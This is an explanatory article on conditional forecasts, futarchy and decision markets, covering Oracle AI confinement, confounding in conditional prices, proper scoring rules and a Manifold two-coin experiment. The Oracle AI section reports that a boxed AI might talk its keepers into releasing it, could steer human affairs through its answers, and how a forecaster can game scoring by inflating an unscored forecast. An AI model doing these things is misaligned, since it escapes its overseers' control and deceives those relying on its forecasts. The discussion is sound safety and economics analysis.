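# Conditional forecasts and decision markets as sources of policy advice

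## Turning "what should we do" into "what happens if we do it"

A conditional forecast gives the probability or expected value of an outcome, given that a stated action or event occurs. Examples are "If the central bank holds interest rates at 4%, inflation next year will average 2.6%" and a surgeon's estimate of a patient's chance of living five years after an operation. A conditional forecast doesn't include a recommendation, but someone who has one for each available action and knows which outcome they want has most of what an adviser would give them. Central banks publish projections for a given path of interest rates, some online organisations choose between options according to betting markets on each one, and some AI researchers have proposed systems that would only answer questions.

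People turn to the method when the direct question is off limits, or when they distrust whoever would answer it. Expert advice on what a government should do combines a prediction with a set of priorities, and the listener cannot easily separate them. An expert who instead says what would happen after each decision supplies only the prediction.

### Oracles and questions of fact

The strictest form of this division comes from AI safety. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow example. They worried that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have great power to steer the future towards goals that might be flawed. Bostrom returned to the design in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*,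 a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he compared the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own.

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong gives a political reason for preferring oracles. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values before they called it safe. All of them could accept the same oracle, because they would agree that a safe one stays confined and answers accurately. Armstrong roughly estimates that a safe oracle should be many orders of magnitude easier to build than a safe autonomous AI, because an oracle's specification can leave out a full description of any group's values, which would be very long. He cautions against taking the arithmetic too literally.

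That agreement only covers some questions, though. The definition of an oracle alone lets users ask "Should we raise the river wall?", and the communist and the libertarian may no longer agree on which answer is accurate. The factual-only rule prevents this by allowing only questions of fact with clear resolution criteria, which means that the question itself states what observation will settle it. Users may never ask what ought to be done, so they can't ask the system for advice. "Will the river pass five metres at the town bridge before 31 December?" is allowed. "Is the river dangerous?" is too vague, and "Should we raise the wall?" fails because no observation could settle it.

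Advice also gives an AI a good way to manipulate people. Armstrong doubts that confinement is enough, since a very capable system might talk its keepers into releasing it. He cites experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and argued his way out in three of five attempts. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests, among other remedies, limiting the system's output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Armstrong thinks that letting it give a probability to three significant figures already adds some risk, though users may then need fewer follow-up questions. A single-number forecast is still almost as restricted, and far more so than a page of reasoned recommendation. Even so, Armstrong grants that an oracle could push human affairs in a particular direction through the content of its answers, and a forecast of what will follow from each option could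 do this.

The rule also doesn't remove whatever aims the system has. *Superintelligence 15* reprints Yudkowsky's old reply to the oracle proposal, which is that a system needs goals just to decide how to think, including which knowledge to acquire and which of the countless possible answers to pick out. Bostrom's chapter also includes the simpler problem that people can misuse an oracle that works perfectly, since accurate answers are as useful to a bad government as to a good one.

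### Two flood defences

Suppose a town council must choose between two flood defences, raising the river wall or turning the farmland upstream into a flood meadow, and the only forecaster it can consult works under the factual-only rule. The council cannot ask which defence to build, but it can agree to judge them by the cost of the works plus all flood damage over the following ten years, as the county surveyor assesses it. It then asks what that total will be if it raises the wall, and what it will be if it creates the meadow instead.

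The wall costs $8 million. The forecaster puts the chance of a flood over the top of it at 10%, with damage of $60 million. Assuming at most one flood in the period, the expected total is 8 + 0.10 × 60, or $14 million. The meadow costs $5 million and leaves a 30% chance of a smaller flood that does $20 million of damage, so its expected total is 5 + 0.30 × 20, or $11 million. The council digs the meadow because its expected total is lower. Nobody recommended this to the council, but a recommendation would probably have added little.

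The council's decision combined forecasts, a measure of what mattered, and a choice to compare expected values, and only the forecasts came from the forecaster. Choosing the measure was a value judgment. If the council had cared most about the chance that any home floods, the same forecasts would have favoured the wall, because that chance was 10% with the wall and 30% with the alternative. Using expected values was also a value judgment, since a town that a $60 million loss would bankrupt has reason to weight the worst case more heavily than by its probability alone.

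The menu is the list of options on which the forecaster gives conditional forecasts. Someone has to write it. Moving forty houses off the river bank might beat both schemes, but the council will not learn this from its two questions, because the comparison can only find the best entry on the list. (With AI systems there is a further worry, that a machine which rates a long enough menu is in effect doing the planning.)

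Only the forecasts are factual claims, which events could prove right or wrong. The council will see what the meadow costs over ten years, but it will never see what the wall would have cost.

### A bet with a refund

The two forecasts could come from one expert or from a crowd betting in conditional markets. A conditional market cancels all trades and returns the money unless a stated condition holds.

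*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a contract on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, on condition that Dynomight drops the pseudonym. A trader buys the contract for $0.12. It can end in three ways.

| What happens | Trader receives | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dynomight stays pseudonymous | $0.12 back | $0 |
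| Dynomight drops the pseudonym and comes out against aspartame | $1 | +$0.88 |
| Dynomight drops the pseudonym and does not come out against aspartame | $0 | −$0.12 |

If the condition holds with probability *c*, and the outcome then occurs with probability *q*, the trader's expected profit is *c* × [0.88*q* − 0.12(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to *c* × (*q* − 0.12). That is zero when *q* is 12%, whatever the value of *c*. Traders buy if they think *q* is higher and sell if they think it is lower, so the price settles near their estimate of the conditional probability. Because of the refund, the likelihood of the condition does not affect the price.

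A trader's incentive still depends on how likely the condition is to hold. A trader who knows that *q* is really 30% can expect to make 18 cents on each contract if the condition is certain to hold. If the condition has a 2% chance, that expected profit falls to about a third of a cent, and the trader's money sits idle in the meantime. Traders will therefore do little research on options that nobody expects to be taken, and the prices of those options deserve less trust.

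A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one per option, whose prices inform or determine the decision. The contracts can be yes-or-no bets, or their payout can vary with the size of the outcome. In the flood case, a contract that pays $1 for each million dollars of the ten-year total should trade at about $14 in the wall market and $11 in the meadow market. Once the council commits to the meadow, everyone in the wall market gets a refund.

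### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government based on this device. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he dates his first posting of decision markets to 25 April 1996 and describes them as a simple combination of two old ideas. One is that speculative markets pool information well, and the other, from decision theory, is that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. He had thought for some years about markets on topics in the news before he combined the two ideas as a graduate student at Caltech and concluded that the most valuable markets would estimate the outcomes of specific choices. He recalls that people interested in prediction markets were usually put off when he pitched this to them.

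Hanson called the use of decision markets in government futarchy. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposed betting markets as a society's "primary common source on matters of fact". A later version with the same title, published in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* (Hanson, 2013), works through three scenarios and thirty-three design issues. Hanson's web manifesto, *Futarchy*, summarizes the proposal. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact, while speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. The market sets one price for welfare if the policy passes and another for welfare if it does not, and the proposal becomes law when these prices clearly imply that it would raise expected welfare. Hanson calls the refundable trades behind these prices "called-off bets".

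Futarchy divides the work in the same way as the flood council. Representatives choose the measure of success, which could start as GDP and later include health, leisure, inequality, happiness and the environment. Traders supply the forecasts. The choice is always between adopting a proposal and not adopting it, and somebody still has to draft the proposal. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines both values and information, and that he wanted to replace only the way it combines information, which it does badly. Like Armstrong on oracles, he claims that the factual half is neutral, so futarchy could produce extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what speculators think would achieve it.

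Hanson also argues against simply asking the experts. Experts in power might serve their own interests, and would soon stop being the relevant experts. He thinks an official advisory role creates similar problems. In a market, no one is appointed as an expert. Anyone who sees an error in the current price can make money by correcting it, while people who wrongly think they are experts lose money and eventually stop trading.

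As evidence that markets forecast well, the manifesto cites racetrack odds that improve on racetrack experts' predictions, orange juice futures that improve on government weather forecasts for Florida, election betting that beats opinion polls, and a market that beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. Hanson concedes that markets overprice long shots when trading is costly, and that prices may swing too much over long periods. The bigger limitation is that none of these examples involves a choice between policies. The events being forecast happen whatever the price, and afterwards everyone can check the forecasts against the results. The examples support the claim that markets pool information, but they don't show whether a market can predict the effects of a government's own actions.

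Futarchy goes further than a question-answering system because market prices determine which laws pass. In milder arrangements, officials could treat the prices as one source of advice among several, or the market could have only the power to veto bills forecast to lower welfare.

### Learning that it happened and making it happen

The question "If the council raises the wall, what will the damage be?" has two meanings, and they can have different answers. The observational meaning is what damage to expect if we learn that the council raised the wall, written P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given X. The interventional meaning is what damage would follow if we made the council raise the wall and left everything else as it was, written P(Y | do(X)). Someone choosing between options needs the interventional answer.

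Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. They are also thinner and richer, smoke less, exercise more and are less likely to have diabetes. Randomised trials break the link with these advantages by assigning the vitamin at random. Their results suggest it may reduce the risk of death a little.

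A made-up population shows how large a gap in death rates can appear even if vitamin D has no effect on anyone. It has 1,000 fit people, of whom 1% die each year, and 1,000 unfit people, of whom 3% die. If 800 of the fit and 200 of the unfit have high vitamin D levels, then 8 + 6 = 14 of the 1,000 people with high levels die, against 2 + 24 = 26 of the 1,000 with low levels. The first group is 54% as likely to die as the second, close to the real figure. But if everyone had high levels, 40 of the 2,000 would die, or 2%, the same as if everyone had low levels. So P(death | high) is 1.4%, while P(death | do(high)) is 2%.

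A market could take bets on whether a random person from this population will die, and refund them unless the person turns out to have high vitamin D. A contract that pays a dollar if the person dies should then cost 1.4 cents. That price is correct for the bet, but it is the wrong number to use when deciding whether to take tablets. Trading won't change it, because traders make money by being right about the cases in which the condition holds, whatever the reason it holds.

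Decisions carry information in the same way. Suppose the council has a confidential survey of the river and will raise the wall only if the survey is alarming. Traders who have not seen the survey know that a decision to raise the wall would mean it was alarming, so they forecast heavy damage in the wall market, and the wall looks worse than it is. Hanson himself pointed out in 2013 that such hidden information can seriously distort advisory prices. If the council tossed a coin, its choice would reveal nothing about the river and the two readings would give the same forecast, but few councils would want to decide that way. Dynomight favours running more conditional markets, and thinks decision-makers should treat the prices as sceptically as they would observational statistics and use them as one piece of information among others.

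### Scoring the forecaster

A forecaster who is not trading in a market needs some other reason to give an honest number. A proper scoring rule provides one by rewarding forecasts so that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The most common is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The forecaster states a probability *p*, and the penalty is the squared error, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

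This rewards honesty. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, the expected penalty for reporting *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

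Scoring by the plain distance between *p* and *y* encourages forecasters to misreport their beliefs. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%, and would do best to report any belief below one half as zero. In the flood case, the most likely outcome under either scheme is no flood, so a forecaster scored by plain distance would forecast zero damage for both, and the council would be comparing only building costs. A forecaster scored by squared error would report the expected damage, which is $6 million for each scheme.

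Scoring rules extend naturally to conditional forecasts if we score only the forecast whose condition came true. This remains proper as long as the forecaster cannot influence which condition that is, but when the council follows the forecasts, the forecaster can. Suppose the council asks for the chance of a flood under each scheme, uses the answers to calculate each scheme's expected total, and later applies the Brier score to the scheme it built. A truthful forecaster says 10% for the wall and 30% for the meadow, the council digs the meadow, and the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who inflates the meadow's figure to 50% raises its expected total to $15 million, the council builds the wall, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The forecaster receives no penalty for the false number because the meadow forecast is never scored.

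Spot checks do not obviously help. Armstrong suggests asking an oracle only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then exhaustively checking perhaps a thousand of its answers, picked at random after it has given them. That would work well for questions in mathematics or engineering, but if the council doesn't build the wall, no amount of time will show what the wall would have cost.

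### What to look for in each case

Whoever supplies the forecasts, whether a market, a central bank, an expert panel or an AI system, four things decide how much they are worth as advice:

- Who wrote the options. A town that was offered a wall and a meadow has learned nothing about moving the houses, and the person who drew up the list may have preferred it that way.
- Whether the answer describes the effect of acting or only what tends to accompany the act. This depends on how the decision comes about and on what the decision-maker knows that the forecaster does not, so the wording of the question rarely settles it.
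- How anyone could check the answer. Events test the forecast for the option taken and usually leave the rest untested, unless someone has randomised the choice or many similar decisions exist to compare.
- What publishing the answer did to the outcome. If the council announces that the meadow will keep the town dry, builders may put houses on the low ground, and the next flood will cost more than the forecast allowed for. Other forecasts come true partly because people believed them.

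## Markets on how a company or party would do under another leader

In an advisory decision market, people trade on how each option would turn out. A company's board or a political party can consider the prices along with other information and still decide for whatever reasons it likes. Choosing a leader looks like a good use for such a market because there are few options, everyone can see whether the leader has changed, and a share price or an election result shows the outcome fairly soon.

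### Hanson's market on the chief executive

In *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk, Hanson paired decisions with measurable outcomes: the dismissal of a chief executive with the share price, US troop movements with war deaths, the choice of president with GDP per head, and a rise in interest rates with unemployment.

The slides derive a conditional price from ordinary bets, without refunds. A trader splits $1 into four tickets: war and troops move, war and troops stay, no war and troops move, no war and troops stay. Exactly one will pay the dollar. If "war and troops move" trades at 6 cents and the two "troops move" tickets together trade at 20 cents, the implied chance of war if the troops move is 6/20, or 30%. Swapping one "troops move" ticket for the other works like a bet with a refund, because both tickets are worthless if the troops stay and the trader neither gains nor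 loses from the swap.

Open Philanthropy (2014) published notes of a conversation in which Hanson set out a more definite plan. He wanted markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter. He guessed that starting them would cost about $1 million, perhaps in a country without legal restrictions on prediction markets. He expected them to make a compelling case for conditional markets in general, because nobody could dispute whether the executive had stayed and the consequences would show fairly soon.

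The condition in that plan is the leader's departure, which includes retirement, illness and a better offer elsewhere. The plan also compares only leaving with staying, and doesn't name a successor. A board considering dismissing its leader needs a forecast of how the company would do after a dismissal, preferably under the replacement it has in mind.

Hanson wrote in *My Best Idea* that organisations willing to try decision markets have been hard to find because their decision-making is usually political. He said the first trials took place in the few years before he was writing.

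### Which candidate would win

More actual market prices exist for party nominations. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research, offered contracts on the 1996 presidential election whose payout depended on both the Republican nominee and the general election result. Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz of the university argued in 2003 that such prices could help people make decisions, most obviously a party's choice of nominee.

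*Prediction Market Mysteries*, an unsigned explainer, describes a made-up 2008 market where trades on a Democratic victory are cancelled unless Hillary Clinton is the nominee. A price of 60 cents gives the Democrats' chance of winning in the scenarios where she is nominated, but doesn't show why she was nominated. She might have won the nomination because the economy had made any Democrat popular that year.

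Where no conditional contract exists, people estimate a candidate's chance of winning if nominated by dividing the price for winning the presidency by the price for winning the nomination. Commentators did this for Joe Biden's possible replacements in 2024, while Democrats argued over whether he should stand aside. The method works tolerably for a frontrunner but badly for an outsider, whose prices are so low that small errors matter. If a candidate trades at 2 cents for the nomination and 1 cent for the presidency, the implied chance of winning as nominee is 50%, but an error of half a cent in the presidency price moves it to 25% or 75%. An outsider would also have to do something remarkable to be nominated at all, and the estimate includes the effect of that on their chance of winning the presidency.

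A subtler calculation appeared in July 2026, when Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) looked at Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Maine. News had changed the odds that he would drop out, and the Democrats' odds of winning had moved at the same time. Write *d* for the chance that he drops out. Then

P(win) = P(win | stay) + *d* × [P(win | drop) − P(win | stay)].

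In an invented example where *d* rises by 30 points and the chance of winning rises by 3, the difference in brackets must be about 3/30, or 10 points. Using the real prices, the blog also estimated that Platner was lowering his party's chances by 10 points compared with an unknown replacement. It concluded that Democrats should use the information.

The calculation assumes that the news moved the Democrats' odds only by changing *d*. The blog acknowledges this and notes that Hanson's contracts would avoid the assumption, because people would trade the two conditional probabilities directly. Even then, the price "if he drops out" would reflect more than the effect of his dropping out. A candidate is more likely to withdraw once a strong replacement has agreed to run or something very damaging has come out, and traders would allow for both. Publishing the price could also change the race, since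 donors and volunteers may desert a candidate who appears to be hurting the party's chances of winning the seat.

Few people still trade these conditional questions. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that monthly trading on all prediction markets rose from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to more than $20 billion in January 2026. Much of the trading is on sport, which made up 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* still described conditional markets on outside events as approaching their public launch. Markets that govern organisations were further along and controlled $50.5 million across 22 of them. Traders have little reason to research a question whose condition is very unlikely to be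 met, such as the nomination of an outsider or the dismissal of a successful chief executive.

### The fired chief

A busy market with well-informed traders could still mislead a board about whether to fire its chief executive. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a company's board is secretly hostile to the company, perhaps because a new owner wants to ruin it. A hostile board fires the chief executive with probability 0.8, and any other board does so with probability 0.1. The shares will be worth 60 under a hostile board and 100 otherwise, and firing the chief executive adds 2 in either case, because the likely successor is slightly better. Traders know these numbers but not whether the board is hostile.

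| Board | Decision | Probability | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Fires the chief | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 62 |
| Hostile | Keeps the chief | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 60 |
| Ordinary | Fires the chief | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 102 |
| Ordinary | Keeps the chief | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 100 |

The board fires the chief in 24% of cases, and two-thirds of those involve a hostile board. The market conditional on firing should therefore settle at (0.16 × 62 + 0.08 × 102) / 0.24, or about 75. Only about 5% of the boards that keep their chief are hostile, so the market conditional on keeping the chief should settle at (0.04 × 60 + 0.72 × 100) / 0.76, or about 98. Anyone comparing the two prices would conclude that firing the chief costs shareholders 23.

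In fact, dismissing the chief raises the value of the shares by 2. If something outside the board forced the dismissal, the probability of a hostile board would still be 0.2, and the shares would be worth 0.2 × 62 + 0.8 × 102 = 94 on average. If something forced the board to keep the chief, they would be worth 92. A board needs these interventional figures to make its decision.

Both market prices are nonetheless correct. If a thousand such companies ran these markets, shares in those that fired their chiefs would average about 75 and shares in the rest about 98, as forecast. Checking the markets' record would therefore reveal no error. The problem would show up only in a comparison where the firing was unrelated to the board's attitude.

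The example also works with less extreme boards. The gap between the prices is the true effect, 2, minus 40 times the difference between two shares: the share of hostile boards among those that fire their chiefs, and the share among those that keep them. The gap changes sign once that difference passes five percentage points, which would happen if hostile boards fired their chiefs 13% of the time and other boards 10%. Replacing a chief usually changes a company's value by much less than the company's general condition does, so even a weak link between that condition and the firing can outweigh the effect of the replacement.

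### Where the gap comes from

Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, states that the difference between the two conditional prices measures the effect of an action if the outcome does not influence the action and nothing else influences both. Statisticians require the same of observational studies.

In the fired-chief example, the board's hostility is a common cause of the firing and the low share price. Anders_H (2015) shows in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* that a common cause can mislead a market even when everybody has the same information. He imagines a presidential election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush in which voters fear a nuclear attack by North Korea. Its leader, Kim Jong-Un, hates Clinton and may soon lose power to a more reasonable rival. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and the winner of the election does not affect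 whether the attack happens in any of them.

| State | Kim overthrown | Election winner | Nuclear attack, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No |

The attack happens in two of the seven equally likely states of the world, so the risk would be 2/7 whichever candidate someone installed. Anders_H's market sells a contract that pays $100 for each combination of winner and outcome. "Clinton wins and there is an attack" is true in one state, so its contract should cost $14.29. Clinton wins in three states, so the two contracts on her victory should cost $42.86 together, and the implied risk under Clinton is 14.29/42.86, or 1/3. The same calculation for Bush gives 14.29/57.14, or 1/4. Voters who followed the prices would elect Bush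 to reduce the risk of an attack, but electing him wouldn't reduce it.

A reader asked when people find out whether Kim has fallen. If they know before the market closes, the risk becomes one half under either candidate, or zero under either, and the false difference disappears. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when people trade first, Kim's fate is settled next, and the election follows. A common cause can therefore create a false difference even if nobody keeps it secret, because it may not have happened yet when people set the prices.

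The outcome can also cause the decision. A recession cuts a company's profits, the shares fall, and the board fires the chief, so low prices go with firings even if every firing helped. Dynomight gives the similar case of a climate treaty that does nothing. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, its signing is evidence that emissions have gone up, and traders will forecast higher emissions with the treaty than without it. Measuring the outcome after the decision avoids this problem. Traders can bet on the share price two years from now, conditional on a firing within the next month, and a later price cannot cause an earlier firing. This doesn't help with the hostile board, whose hostility comes before both the firing and the later price.

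A decision can also reveal what the decider knows, as the town council's would if it rested on a confidential survey. In 2022, traders in a play-money market bet on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine. The price implied an 18% chance, and the prices of related markets implied 5.4% if NATO did not declare one. Dynomight thinks the most likely explanation is that NATO and Russian aircraft would clash and the conflict would escalate. But outsiders didn't know how bold NATO's leaders were. A no-fly zone would have shown that they were bold, and bold leaders might also send tanks. Some unknown part of the 12.6-point gap therefore reflects the leaders' boldness, and would remain even if the no-fly zone itself were harmless.

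### Hanson's reply

Hanson has discussed this problem since 1999 under the name decision selection bias. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives his own version, about a chief executive. Traders know roughly how the shares would do if the board kept or dismissed him, while the board knows exactly and chooses whichever is better for the shares. The price for each option then averages only the cases in which that option was better. Suppose the shares would be worth 100 if he were dismissed, and either 130 or 60, with equal probability, if he stayed. The average if he stayed is 95, so given what outsiders know, the board should dismiss him. But the board keeps him only when the shares would be worth 130, so the price is 130 for keeping him and 100 for dismissing him, and he appears to be worth keeping.

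He designed his figure as a worst case, and he draws other patterns to show that the problem is rare overall. The drawings assume a board that wants the best result for shareholders. They are little help in judging how often prices mislead when the board has other aims, as in the fired-chief example, or when the decision depends on something that affects the company whoever runs it.

When Dynomight renewed the criticism in 2025, Hanson answered with a post titled "Decision-conditional prices reflect causal chances". In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson explains that he was answering the common claim that decision markets reveal only correlations. In the discussion under Dynomight's essay, he argued that market estimates converge on the most profitable version of the conditional probability, and that decision-makers should use this version too.

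In the fired-chief example, a trader who thinks causally and pays 94 for the shares conditional on a firing will lose about 19 on average when the chief is fired, because the shares will then be worth about 75. Traders therefore do better to price the shares at 75, and a board that relies on that price will keep a chief it should have fired.

Hanson's stronger point, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is that the conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices lack. In the example, if traders knew that the board was hostile, the prices would be 62 for firing and 60 for keeping. If they knew that it was ordinary, the prices would be 102 and 100. Either pair shows the gain of 2 from firing. The condition also explains the North Korean case, where the false difference disappears once traders learn Kim's fate.

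He therefore recommends that people with inside knowledge of the decision be free to trade, and that the organisation announce the moment of decision just beforehand, so that traders needn't fear that something learned later will sway it. Where nobody knows when the decision will come, he would break it into steps and offer a market just before each one, with waiting as one of the options. His 2014 plan for Fortune 500 companies doesn't follow this advice, because a price set today for a departure at any time in the next quarter leaves up to three months for news to arrive before the decision.

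How well the remedies work depends on who holds the information. A board that has seen the quarter's accounts early can publish them, but a hostile owner is unlikely to announce a plan to wreck the company, and a clear timetable won't reveal it. An insider could profit by selling shares for 98, conditional on the chief staying, when they will be worth 60, but most people who know the secret want to keep it. Hanson would also accept a market that makes the decision itself, or one that includes some random decisions. In both cases the board doesn't make the decision at least some of the time, so the market is no longer purely advisory.

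For elections, he has suggested a market whose bets count only if the vote is nearly tied, since the winner of a very close race is more or less random. Dynomight likes this but notes that if one candidate tends to dispute close results, a narrow win for the opponent could set off riots and tempt foreign enemies. The market would then make the opponent look worse because of a danger that a clear victory would have avoided.

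Another approach is to run separate markets for each value of the common cause and average their prices. For the fired chief, traders would bet on the share price if a hostile board fires him and, in a separate market, if a board that isn't hostile does. Weighting the prices of 62 and 102 by the 0.2 and 0.8 chances of each kind of board gives the correct 94. But somebody would have to rule afterwards on whether the board had been hostile, which is too vague a question for clear resolution criteria. The number of markets also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no factors and two options make 2,048 markets, all but one of which would end in refunds. Anders_H thinks the approach infeasible, partly because people will disagree about which factors to include. Dynomight adds that controlling for the wrong ones, such as a consequence of the firing, introduces new errors.

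*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a post from January 2026, claims that no payout structure can both reward traders for using causal knowledge and let anyone act on that knowledge. This seems fair as a warning about boards that know things traders don't, but it is too strong as a general rule, because ordinary refunds give the right answer for the fired chief once traders know what the board knows.

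### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have a related dispute about how to choose well. In evidential decision theory, the best act is the one with the highest expected value, calculated with the observational probability P(Y | X). Causal decision theory instead uses the probability that the act would bring the outcome about, which is close to P(Y | do(X)). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defends the causal side on the grounds that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

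Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for comparing evidential and causal decision theory. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts two boxes in front of you. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. People who take one box can expect $990,000 and people who take both can expect $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the extra box adds $1,000 whatever the other contains.

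Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, contracts on the winnings conditional on each choice would trade at $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so a government that followed the prices would take one box.

Hanson has not taken a consistent position on whether decision-makers need causal estimates. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* he writes that there is "simply no need to assess such a causal relation", because under standard decision theory one should pick the option with the highest expected utility. *Decision Selection Bias* starts from the opposite premise, that a decision-maker wants to know what each decision would cause. In his exchange with Dynomight he took no position on which kind of conditional is needed for decisions, and asked only that the traders and the decider use the same kind.

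Dynomight makes the whole argument in the language of observational studies and randomised trials, without using causal or evidential decision theory, and lists Oesterheld's post among earlier discussions of the "same (similar?) point". The argument is better kept separate from decision theory, because calling the market evidential suggests that someone who accepts evidential decision theory can also accept the market's advice, which is false in the example of the fired chief. Under evidential decision theory, a board should use its own probabilities, given everything it knows, including whether it is hostile. An ordinary board would therefore compare 102 with 100 and fire the chief. The market's 75 and 98 are the right conditional estimates for outsiders, who have to guess what sort of board would fire the chief, but under both theories the board should ignore them.

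## The two-coin market

A board that acts on private information distorts the prices it consults. Automatically choosing the option with the higher price would keep anyone's private motives from affecting the decision, but in June 2025 Dynomight argued that the prices would still mislead, and gave an example with two coins. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, turned the example into a working market.

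### A plain coin and a trick coin

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders could buy contracts on either coin that paid $1 in play money if it landed heads. Twenty-four hours before the market closed, everyone would learn which way coin B lands. After the close, Bailey would flip the coin with the higher price and refund every bet on the other one.

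Before the reveal, coin A was one percentage point more likely than coin B to land heads, so it was the better choice for anyone who wanted heads. All the traders knew this, and none had private information, but they still bid B up to about 90%, far above A. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins, hoping to correct the prices, but the gap stayed. Dynomight had predicted this result.

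One play-money market cannot show how often this would happen with real policies. It is better evidence that traders see the incentive and act on it.

### Why a buyer would pay too much

Dynomight's explanation starts with a single bent coin. A buyer guesses that it has a 40% chance of landing heads, so a contract that pays $1 on heads is worth about 40 cents. Then the seller changes the terms. After the buyer pays, the seller scans the coin with a laser and has a supercomputer simulate millions of flips. If more than half come up heads, the seller flips the real coin and the bet counts. Otherwise the buyer gets the money back.

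Suppose the buyer's 40% is the average of two possible rates of heads, 20% and 60%, that the buyer considers equally likely. Under the new terms the bet counts only if the true rate is 60%, so the contract is worth 60 cents. A buyer who pays 55 cents gets a refund half the time and expects to make 5 cents the other half. The buyer's opinion of the coin is the same as before, and only the refund terms have changed.

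In the last step, other traders replace the scanner. The seller lets them bid on the coin for a while and flips it only if the price settles above 50 cents. Some of them may know something about the coin, so the price works as a less accurate scan. If the price settles above 50 cents seven times in ten for the 60% coin and three times in ten for the 20% coin, the contract is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 cents. That is less than with the scanner but still more than the buyer's honest estimate.

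### What a contract on coin B is worth

A contract on B counts only if Bailey flips B, and he flips B only if its price is higher at the close. That should happen if B turns out to be the heads coin and not otherwise. Allow a 5% chance that the prices pick the wrong coin, whatever the news. Bailey then flips B in two situations:

- B always lands heads and the prices correctly favour it, with probability 0.59 × 0.95 = 0.5605.
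- B always lands tails and the prices favour it by mistake, with probability 0.41 × 0.05 = 0.0205.

The chance of heads, given that Bailey flips B, is therefore

0.5605 / (0.5605 + 0.0205) ≈ 0.96.

So the contract on B is worth 96 cents. A contract on A is worth 60 cents, because A's chance of heads is the same whenever Bailey flips it. A trader who thinks B should cost 59 cents and sells it at 90 usually loses 10 cents when the bet counts, and only occasionally wins 90. On average, the trader loses nearly 4 cents per contract. Pushing B down to 59 cents was therefore unprofitable, which is probably why the derivative markets didn't change the original prices.

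The value of B falls as the prices become less reliable at picking the right coin.

| Chance that the prices pick the wrong coin | Value of a contract on B |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 |
| 5% | $0.96 |
| 14% | $0.90 |
| 30% | $0.77 |
| 50% | $0.59 |

Manifold's 90% is consistent with traders expecting a mistake about one time in seven, although caution could also have kept the price down. Hanson models the problem as a decision tree with the same error rate for both kinds of coin, and he also finds a price far above 59 cents when errors are rare.

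B costs more than A until the error rate reaches 49%. Dynomight's coins differ by only one percentage point, but the reversal can also happen when the gap is much larger. With a 5% error rate, a trick coin with only a 10% chance of being the heads coin would be worth 0.095 / 0.14, or 68 cents, still more than A.

### A misleading price and a good choice

Bailey's rule still leads to good choices. Dynomight acknowledges that the closing prices ranked the coins correctly, because by then everyone knew what B was. Someone who waits for the reveal flips B if it always lands heads and A if it doesn't, and gets heads with probability 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, compared with 60% for flipping A without waiting.

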